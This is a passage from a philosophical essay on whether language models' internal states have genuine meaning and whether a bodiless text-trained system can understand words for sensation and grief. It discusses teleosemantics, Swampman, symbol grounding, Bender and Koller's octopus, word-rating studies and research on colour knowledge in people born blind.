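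Dretske had credited dogs with less understanding in 1985. The philosopher Ansgar Beckermann quotes him as saying of machines and dogs that "it isn't the meaning of the signs that figures in the explanation" of what they do. He thought a sniffer dog could detect marijuana but had no concept of it. Even on the later theory, the dog's brain state may mean only "that smell", since nothing in her training depended on marijuana being an illegal drug.

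Fodor objected that Dretske's theory needs a moment at which learning stops. While a dog is being trained, its response to the wrong bag helps settle what its internal state means, and only after training can such a response count as a mistake. But an animal's learning has no clear end. In this respect, the theory suits language models better than dogs, because developers usually stop adjusting a model's parameters before they release it.

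### Selection without learning

Ruth Millikan, another American philosopher, gave a broader account in the 1980s. In her view, a thing's purpose is whatever its predecessors did that explains why things of that kind still exist. Hearts both pump blood and thump, but their purpose is to pump, because pumping kept our ancestors alive. A diseased heart that can't pump still has that purpose but fails to fulfill it.

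The same reasoning explains how inner states get their meaning. A frog will snap at a lead pellet tossed past it because its eye sends its brain the same signal as for a fly. That signal means food because it helped ancestral frogs when the small dark object was food, so the frog has made a mistake about the pellet. No frog had to learn to respond this way. Dretske would object that the signal's meaning doesn't explain what this particular frog does, because evolution had fixed the connection between the signal and snapping before the frog could respond to anything.

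On Millikan's account, a competence that evolution built in can involve meaning just as a learned one can. Even the metal strip in a thermostat has a purpose, though that purpose comes from the engineer's intentions. Dretske gives learning special importance, whereas Millikan treats it as one kind of selection among several.

### A duplicate with no past

In 1987 Donald Davidson, whose theory of metaphor appeared earlier, described a case that is a problem for both theories. Lightning kills Davidson in a swamp and, by chance, turns a dead tree into an exact physical duplicate of him. The duplicate, Swampman, walks home, greets Davidson's friends and continues his work in philosophy, and nobody notices a difference. But Swampman has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so both theories imply that none of his states has a purpose and that his words mean nothing, even when he says he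 is tired.

That is hard to believe of someone who could explain at length what he meant. According to *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, defenders of historical theories reply that they are making an empirical claim about representation, not analysing our everyday idea of it, so we should distrust the intuition rather than the theory. *What really lives in the swamp* (2025) defends Swampman by arguing that such thought experiments work much like common scientific experiments. That seems fair, since experimenters also create unnatural conditions to separate things that usually go together.

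The same paper begins with Jonathan Weisberg's joke that an iPhone created by a random quantum fluctuation would still cost $579. A banknote created in the same way would be worthless if the bank knew where it came from. Some properties depend on history, and people disagree about Swampman because they disagree about whether meaning is one of them.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière accept the odd result for machines. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), they imagine an untrained language model whose random starting parameters happen to match a trained model's exactly. They say that its internal states would represent nothing, although even brief further training would begin to change this. An ordinary copy of a trained model is different, because its parameters come from training.

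The two models would respond identically to every user. If a frightened person wrote to the accidental one, it would pick up the same hints as the other and suggest the same sensible things. A system's history may determine whether its states have original meaning, but it doesn't affect what the system can do now.

### Were people designed too?

Dennett thought the search for original meaning was misguided. His example was an American vending machine that accepts quarters. Between 1966 and 1984, Panama issued coins that such machines couldn't distinguish from quarters. In the United States, accepting a Panamanian coin is a mistake. If a Panamanian company then chooses the machine for its ability to detect the local coins, accepting an American quarter becomes the mistake, although nothing inside the machine has changed.

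Most philosophers would agree about the vending machine but say people are different. To challenge them, Dennett imagined someone who wants to hibernate until 2401 and builds a robot to protect her body. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and perhaps form alliances with other robots. Over four centuries it may take up projects that she would have hated. If its meanings are still only derived, because she built it for her own purposes, then ours are derived too, since natural selection in effect built us to preserve our genes.

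A believer in original meaning can answer that natural selection has no purposes, so we have nobody to borrow our meanings from. This separates us from the robot, but it doesn't clearly favour people over trained networks. Engineers have purposes when they train a network, but the procedure that adjusts its parameters is about as blind as natural selection. Dretske himself told Dennett that people could build an artefact that acquired original meaning by learning, although it couldn't have any when it was first built.

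Dennett also accepted the unwelcome consequence that if two accounts of a state's purpose are equally good, there is no further fact about which one is right. The frog's signal might mean "fly" or "small dark moving thing", and the meaning of our own thoughts could be just as unsettled. Dretske wanted a definite answer. Dennett's argument shows that we can't dismiss a machine just because somebody designed it, but it doesn't show that any machine understands what it says.

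### What does training select for?

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), the final version of Coelho Mollo and Millière's paper, sets two conditions for a language model's internal states to be about the world. The states must carry information about something in the world, and a selection process must have given them the function of carrying that information.

A model trained on text can meet the first condition fairly easily. People write about floods because there are floods, so a model that learns from their writing is indirectly connected to floods. Most of us are connected to enriched uranium only indirectly, but we can still think about it.

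The second condition is harder, because pretraining rewards a model only for predicting tokens. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that keeping track of the world can be the most efficient way to do this. People can describe the same situation in thousands of ways, so a network may need fewer parameters to represent the situation than to memorise all the descriptions. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a network trained only on written records of Othello games. It developed an internal encoding of which squares were "mine", "yours" or empty. When researchers changed a square in this encoding from "yours" to "mine", the network's predictions changed to match the altered board.

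Othello has a few strict rules and ordinary writing doesn't, so Coelho Mollo and Millière make this claim only for limited domains. Whether it extends to emotion is uncertain. Claude's "afraid" vector responded to the dangerous dose of painkiller, so it carries information about danger. But many of the frightened people in the corpus that shaped it are characters in novels, so the vector's function may be to track fear as writers portray it. Those portrayals are mostly a good guide to real fear, though they probably overstate how often frightened people faint.

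Learning about the world through other people's words is less of a handicap for understanding metaphor. Someone who hears "John is a shark" needs to know what people believe about sharks, even if those beliefs are wrong, and writing is excellent evidence of what people believe.

### Does feedback from people change it?

Coelho Mollo and Millière are more confident about post-training. Suppose judges prefer "Canberra" to "Sydney" as the capital of Australia because it is true. Internal states that help the model give true answers then survive training because of the information they carry about the world. On this account, carrying that information becomes their function. Such states can also misrepresent the world, and original meaning requires that possibility.

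The philosopher Grindrod objects that base models are already impressive, so it would be odd if post-training, a relatively marginal procedure, made the difference between meaning something and meaning nothing. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressive performance and meaning are separate matters. A simple animal can have meaningful inner states, and a complicated system might produce impressive text without any. The reply is reasonable, but it is still strange that a base model and its post-trained successor might both write "Canberra" and possibly only the successor would be referring to the city.

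A more serious problem is that judges reward what they believe to be true. If they all thought Sydney was the capital of Australia, training would favour "Sydney". The function of the model's internal state may then be to track the judges' opinions rather than the facts, which would make the model like the vending machine, whose mistakes depend on what its owners want. Cojocariu, in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, also maintains that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved. Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that judges can look up the capital and are usually right about such things.

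That answer is weaker for emotional support. The people who compare two replies to a widower are rarely widowed themselves, and even more rarely the man being comforted. Their preferences may select for states that track either what comforts him or what sounds comforting to an onlooker. To select for states that track what comforts him, the makers would need to ask him whether the reply helped, preferably some time later.

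Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that language models would understand anything, even if feedback did everything they hope. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what successful grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. Grounding would at least remove one objection. If a model's statements about grief are really about grief, a critic can't dismiss them all as marks that have meaning only because we interpret them, though the critic could still say that the model understands grief badly.

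### Whose goal was it?

The makers chose the corpus, the objective and the judges' instructions, so perhaps everything the model learned should be credited to them. Two readers raised similar objections in response to a philosophy blog post by Coelho Mollo and Millière about their paper. Wolfgang Stegemann said that meaning enters the system from outside, through the people who write the corpus, set the targets and interpret the output. Wojciech Kryszak compared a language model to a PID controller, a device that can keep an oven at a steady temperature. People tune both and judge whether they have succeeded.

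A competence can belong to the learner even when other people chose what was learned. Suppose a girl learns French at school. The government put French on the curriculum, a publisher selected the texts, and her teacher gives marks for the answers he wants. When she tells a friend in Lyon years later that she is homesick, nobody would attribute what she means to the people who shaped her lessons. Other people choose much of what we all learn, so if that choice made the result theirs, very little of our knowledge would be our own.

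The girl differs from a language model in important ways. She could feel homesick, and had English words for it, before her first French lesson. She can use her French for things the ministry never considered, or refuse to speak it again. A model has no life before training, and every change to its parameters serves an objective that somebody chose. These differences may well affect whether it understands homesickness. But a critic who relies on them is objecting that the model has no experiences or wishes of its own, and that objection would be just as serious if nobody had chosen the model's objective.

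Kryszak's comparison overlooks the role of the designer's knowledge, which Dretske thought important. The engineer who builds an oven controller decides that one quantity inside it will stand for the gap between the actual and the desired temperature, and tuning settles only how strongly the device reacts. The engineer's knowledge therefore explains why that quantity has its effect. Nobody had the corresponding knowledge about Claude. Anthropic chose an objective for it but had to search for the fear vector after training, as a scientist might search for the pattern in the sniffer dog's brain.

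### Further reach, stranger failures

For someone who relies on a machine, the most important differences between learned and built-in competence are practical. Learning usually goes further where nobody can write down the rules. Barnden had to give his program a list of correspondences, while GPT-4 interpreted dozens of poetic metaphors without one. Built-in rules work better for addition. A few lines of code can add numbers of any length, but a network that has learned from examples may fail on sums longer than those it was trained on.

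Learned skills also fail less predictably. Anyone who reads ELIZA's script can predict its misplaced condolences, but nobody could have predicted from Gemma-2-2B's parameters that training on yes-or-no labels would lower its score on reference.

Dretske's account helps explain this. Learning gives control to whatever inner state coincided with success, so it can't separate things that always occurred together. If the handler hid all his marijuana in leather suitcases, the dog may have learned to find leather. Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously the possibility that a model's states represent things partly alien to us, because the features that help with prediction needn't match human concepts. A state that seems to track grief might instead track the solemn style in which people usually write about it. The model would then recognize grief in most mourners but miss it in a widow who makes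 jokes.

The handler can test his dog by hiding marijuana in a canvas bag. A model's testers have to think of a case like the joking widow before they can test it, and they will miss some cases. A company might therefore not want to rely entirely on a learned skill in a dangerous situation. It could add a hand-written rule that displays an emergency number whenever a message contains certain words, such as "overdose". The engineers would know exactly when the rule will work, and that it will miss a user who writes only that she has found someone to take her cat. A language model may well recognize that she is considering suicide, but its makers can't guarantee that it will.

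## Can a system without a body understand words for sensation and feeling?

A language model trained only on text has to learn what "sour", "itch" and "grief" mean from the words that appear around them. Some researchers think no amount of text makes this possible. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still deeply divided over whether such models understand what they read and write.

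### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the classic statement of the difficulty, Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every entry leads only to more unfamiliar characters, so the reader never finds out what any of them means.

Harnad considered two people trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary alone. Someone who already speaks another language might manage it with great difficulty, as codebreakers have done with ancient languages, by drawing on that language and their knowledge of the world. Someone learning Chinese as a first language would, he thought, have no chance. He compared a purely symbolic model of the mind to this second learner.

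His solution was to connect some words to the senses. A child who sees enough horses learns which features distinguish them from mules and donkeys, and uses "horse" to name whatever has those features. If she can also recognise stripes, she can learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes", so not every word needs its own connection to the senses. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) examines how many words must be grounded in the senses before the rest can be learned from definitions.

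Harnad was writing about programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and he thought neural networks might be able to recognise the things those symbols refer to. But a network trained only on text has no sensory input from which to recognise a horse either. In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) says he is surprised by how much ChatGPT can do. He still denies that it understands, and he suspects that it benefits from regularities in language itself that emerge only in enormous quantities of text.

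### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020) imagined a similar learner in *Climbing towards NLU*. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus that is good at statistics taps the cable. He knows no English and can't see the islands, but he learns to predict B's replies. Eventually he gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

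Small talk goes well. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks what B thinks. The octopus doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, but he notices that the message resembles earlier ones about mangoes and nails, which B used to praise, so he writes, "Cool idea, great job!" A is satisfied because she assumes the writer understood her. Later a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, but he has no idea what to tell her.

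The argument behind the story goes roughly as follows:

1. Meaning is a relation between the form of language, such as marks or sounds, and what speakers intend to communicate, which concerns something outside language.
2. A system trained only to predict text receives only form.
3. Form alone doesn't carry enough information to recover that relation.
4. So such a system can't learn meaning, no matter how much text it receives.

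Most replies reject the third premise. *Understanding AI* (2024) argues that large bodies of text mirror the world, so language models already understand language in an elementary way. If people write about tying things with rope and never about eating it, a model can learn something about rope. Bender and Koller answer that similarity between words is only a weak reflection of meaning, and that the octopus still couldn't pick out a rope if someone showed him one. But the philosopher Hilary Putnam used the words "elm" and "beech" competently even though he admitted he couldn't tell the trees apart. Unlike the octopus, however, he could have gone to a tree and asked a botanist what it was.

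The bear example is also less convincing than it was. In 2019 Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 A's plea for help against the bear, and it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" A chatbot today would give sensible advice. Bender and Koller could fairly say that the web is full of advice about bears, whereas the octopus had heard only two people chatting. But they also argued that a system without meaning would have to memorise infinitely many replies to keep up with new topics. Othello-GPT, a network that learned to track the state of a board from written records of moves, suggests that a network may have a method that needs less memorisation.

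The second premise doesn't fit current chatbots well. Bender and Koller limited their claim to systems trained only to predict text, and they allowed that photographs, or labels for how one sentence relates to another, might teach a system some meaning. Most leading chatbots have also learned from images and people's judgements. It is less clear how much this helps with the word "grief", since a judge who prefers one letter of condolence to another tells the model hardly anything about how a loss feels.

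The octopus thought experiment also combines two objections that *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) keeps apart. One is that the octopus's words aren't connected to ropes and coconuts. The other is that he doesn't mean anything by them, because he has no intention of telling A anything about her catapult. The second objection matters a great deal if a chatbot says it is sorry. It matters less for understanding a widow who describes her own grief, because a reader mainly needs to know what she is talking about.

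### Rating flowers and justice

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tried to measure what text leaves out. They took ratings that people had given to about 4,400 English words, including "flower" and "justice", and had four models rate the same words. The ratings covered 18 dimensions in three groups:

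- **General:** how pleasant or exciting the word is, how much control it makes people feel, how large, masculine or feminine, concrete and easy to imagine the thing is.
- **Senses:** how far people experience it by sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell or interoception, which is the sense of what is happening inside one's own body.
- **Movement:** how far people experience it through actions of the legs, arms, mouth, torso or the rest of the head.

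They then tested whether a model agreed with individual people as closely as people agreed with each other. The table gives the number of dimensions on which they found no sign that the model agreed less closely.

| Model | General (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor results on movement. People seldom describe their movements in writing, and concepts of movement may depend more on having a body.

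Emotion involves both non-sensory qualities, such as pleasantness, and bodily sensations. The models did best at rating how pleasant a word is, and GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.93 with people's average ratings. On pleasantness and excitement, all four models agreed with individual people more closely than people agreed with each other. This is not very surprising, because a model's rating may resemble an average of many people's ratings, which is usually closer to each person's rating than another individual's is. Interoception, which includes feeling a pounding heart or a tight stomach, counted as a sense. GPT-4 nearly matched people on it, but the other three models were far behind.

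Xu and colleagues first asked models to what extent they experienced each word with their senses. The models' responses were that they had no bodies, so the researchers asked to what extent humans experience each word this way. Someone who has never smelled a flower could answer that question correctly. A model that fails lacks some knowledge that people have, but success doesn't show whether a model understands what a rose smells like.

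GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 only on text. The more closely people's ratings connected a dimension with sight, the more the newer model tended to improve on the older one. The connection with sight accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in improvement between OpenAI's two models, and 26 per cent between Google's. Performance on touch improved too, perhaps because we can see much of what we touch.

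Images may not explain all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5, since GPT-4 was better at most things. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4.

The rating scale itself causes problems for models. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, which can process images, and found a correlation of −0.08 between its ratings of how visual things are and people's ratings. After they trained it on people's ratings of English words, the correlation was above 0.8 on seven of eleven dimensions of sense and movement. Training it on Dutch ratings also improved its English ratings.

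Training GPT-4o-mini on ratings of about 2,400 words more likely taught it how to express on this scale what it had already picked up from text than taught it a great deal about bodies. Training it with questions and answers about the senses barely improved its ratings, which also suggests that the form of the task matters. Some of what Xu and colleagues measured may therefore be unfamiliarity with the task rather than the effect of having no body.

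### What people born blind know about colour

Studying people who have never seen colour is a natural way to test how far talk can replace a sense. Aristotle thought nobody could think without mental images. Empiricist philosophers such as John Locke expected that a person born blind might learn that marigolds are yellow but would not really understand colour.

In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) found nearly the opposite. Blind participants had missed some of the facts about colour but understood how it works. They were less likely than sighted participants to say that bananas are yellow. But both groups reasoned that two bananas, or two stop signs, probably have the same colour and that two cars may well not. Both groups also gave similar explanations and reasoned similarly about objects the researchers had invented.

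Blind people also share many of the associations that metaphors depend on. Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2025), in *Learning about color from language*, note that many people blind from birth connect red with heat and blue with cold much as sighted people do. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from an early age judge red to be heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do. People seem to learn most of this association from how others talk, but perhaps not all of it.

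Talk is worse at conveying what everyone can see. In *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) argue that sighted people's language doesn't help blind people learn the typical colours of animals. This isn't very surprising, because sighted people rarely mention that a sheep is white, and the phrase "black sheep" is common.

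These studies show that a person can understand a good deal about a sensation she has never had. The same may not be true of a language model, because a blind person has several advantages over it. When she learns that red is hot, she already knows what heat feels like. She can ask her sister whether her shirt matches her trousers, and so find out if she has misunderstood. She also needs far less language. Xu and colleagues mention an estimate that GPT-3's training text would take a person 20,000 years to read.

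In Harnad's terms, a person born blind resembles someone learning Chinese as a second language. She has fewer grounded words than a sighted person, but the evidence suggests that she has enough to learn words for what she can't see. A model trained only on text has no grounded words, so comparing it to a blind person is misleading. The comparison is even weaker for emotion, because people born blind have been frightened, ashamed and bereaved like everyone else.

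A study of colour metaphors, reported in Neuroscience News' *Can AI Truly Grasp Colorful Metaphors Without Seeing Color?*, found that colour-blind adults and adults with full colour vision had very similar associations between colours and unfamiliar words or abstract concepts. GPT's associations were consistent but considerably different from those of both groups. However, most colour-blind people see some colours, so the similarity between the two groups can't show what people learn about colour from language alone.

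### "A weight on my chest"

Suppose a widow says that since her husband died there has been a weight on her chest. How much a system without a body misses in her words depends partly on what grief is. In "What Is an Emotion?" (1884), the psychologist William James argued that an emotion is our feeling of the changes in our own bodies. He thought that grief without tears and a pang in the breastbone would be only a "feelingless cognition that certain circumstances are deplorable". The physiologist Walter Cannon objected in 1927 that fear, rage and even a fever produce much the same changes in the internal organs, so feeling those changes can't be what distinguishes fear from rage.

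Cannon's objection is a good one, but it is compatible with the more modest view that an emotion includes both bodily feeling and the person's appraisal of her situation. On that view, a system without a body might know all about the appraisal and still lack something. There are two accounts of what it lacks.

On the first account, a system without a body lacks only acquaintance, the knowledge that comes from experiencing a thing. The philosopher Frank Jackson imagined a scientist, Mary, who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn what red looks like. Yet she had understood the word "red" for years, and could have explained what a red traffic light means. Similarly, a male obstetrician will never feel labour pain, but it would be odd to say that he doesn't know what his patients mean by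 "pain".

In the same way, a model can explain that the widow finds it hard to breathe, that the feeling stays with her when she is thinking about something else, and that nobody can lift it off her. It may also suggest that she see a doctor, because a weight on the chest can be a sign of heart disease. If it can do all this, it fully understands her words, and anything still missing is a matter of the model's experience.

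On the second account, a system without a body lacks part of the concept. Theories of grounded cognition hold that thinking about grief partly consists of reviving traces of what one has felt, seen and done. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) cites experiments in which people relied more on interoception for emotion concepts than for other abstract ones. Supporters of this view can also point out that the obstetrician builds his idea of labour pain from pains he has felt, such as toothache. The blind person who understands red through heat, the nearest real equivalent to Mary, also draws on a familiar sensation.

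The widow similarly uses weight, a sensation her listener knows, to tell him about grief, which he may not have felt. She presumably wants the comparison to help him understand what her grief is like. A system that has felt neither can follow the connection between the two descriptions, but it can't use the weight to find out what the grief is like.

### Knowing about feelings and thinking of them

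Chlapanis and colleagues asked 21 models to list whatever properties or situations they associated with each of 293 abstract nouns. They then sorted the answers into four kinds: sensation and movement, inner states and emotion, social life, and association with other words. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all gave many more word associations than people did in an earlier study, and far fewer inner states and emotions.

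The researchers also checked whether models and people gave the same kinds of answer for the same words. The best model's answers had a correlation of about 0.37 with people's, while the answers of two groups of people would have a correlation of about 0.97 with each other. Larger models weren't reliably closer to people. A second experiment, which included emotion words, produced similar figures. The models resembled one another much more than they resembled people.

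When the researchers instead asked the models to rate how strongly words relate to emotion, sensation and so on, the best correlation was 0.76, against about 0.89 for people, and larger models did better. So the models can identify fairly well which words involve feelings, but they don't begin from feelings as people do. This fits the second account but doesn't prove it. Post-training may just have taught chatbots to answer questions about words the way a reference book does, and a model that named fewer feelings in a list might still recognise every one of them in the widow.

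These three models can all process images, so learning from pictures evidently hasn't removed the difference. This makes sense, because a photograph of a funeral shows only how grief looks from outside. Xu and colleagues hope for more from robots that act on the world. A robot with pressure sensors could ground "weight" in Harnad's sense, because it could pick out heavy things by lifting them. Searle would deny that this gave the robot any understanding, as he did in his answer to the robot reply. Even if the robot did understand weight, it would have first-hand experience of only the source of the widow's metaphor, and not the target, unless something could also go badly for it.

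A better test of the two accounts would use new metaphors. Suppose a man says, "Since the funeral I've been holding a door shut with my foot." Anyone who has done this knows that it leaves the hands free, that the leg soon aches, and that one can't walk away. An experimenter could write many new metaphors, some based on movement and others on how things look, and ask people and models what the speaker might say next. If the models did worse than people only on the movement metaphors, she could give them a paragraph describing what it is like to hold a door shut with a foot. If that closed the gap, the models had lacked only information that text can supply. If it didn't, that would be some evidence that part of the concept depends on having a body.
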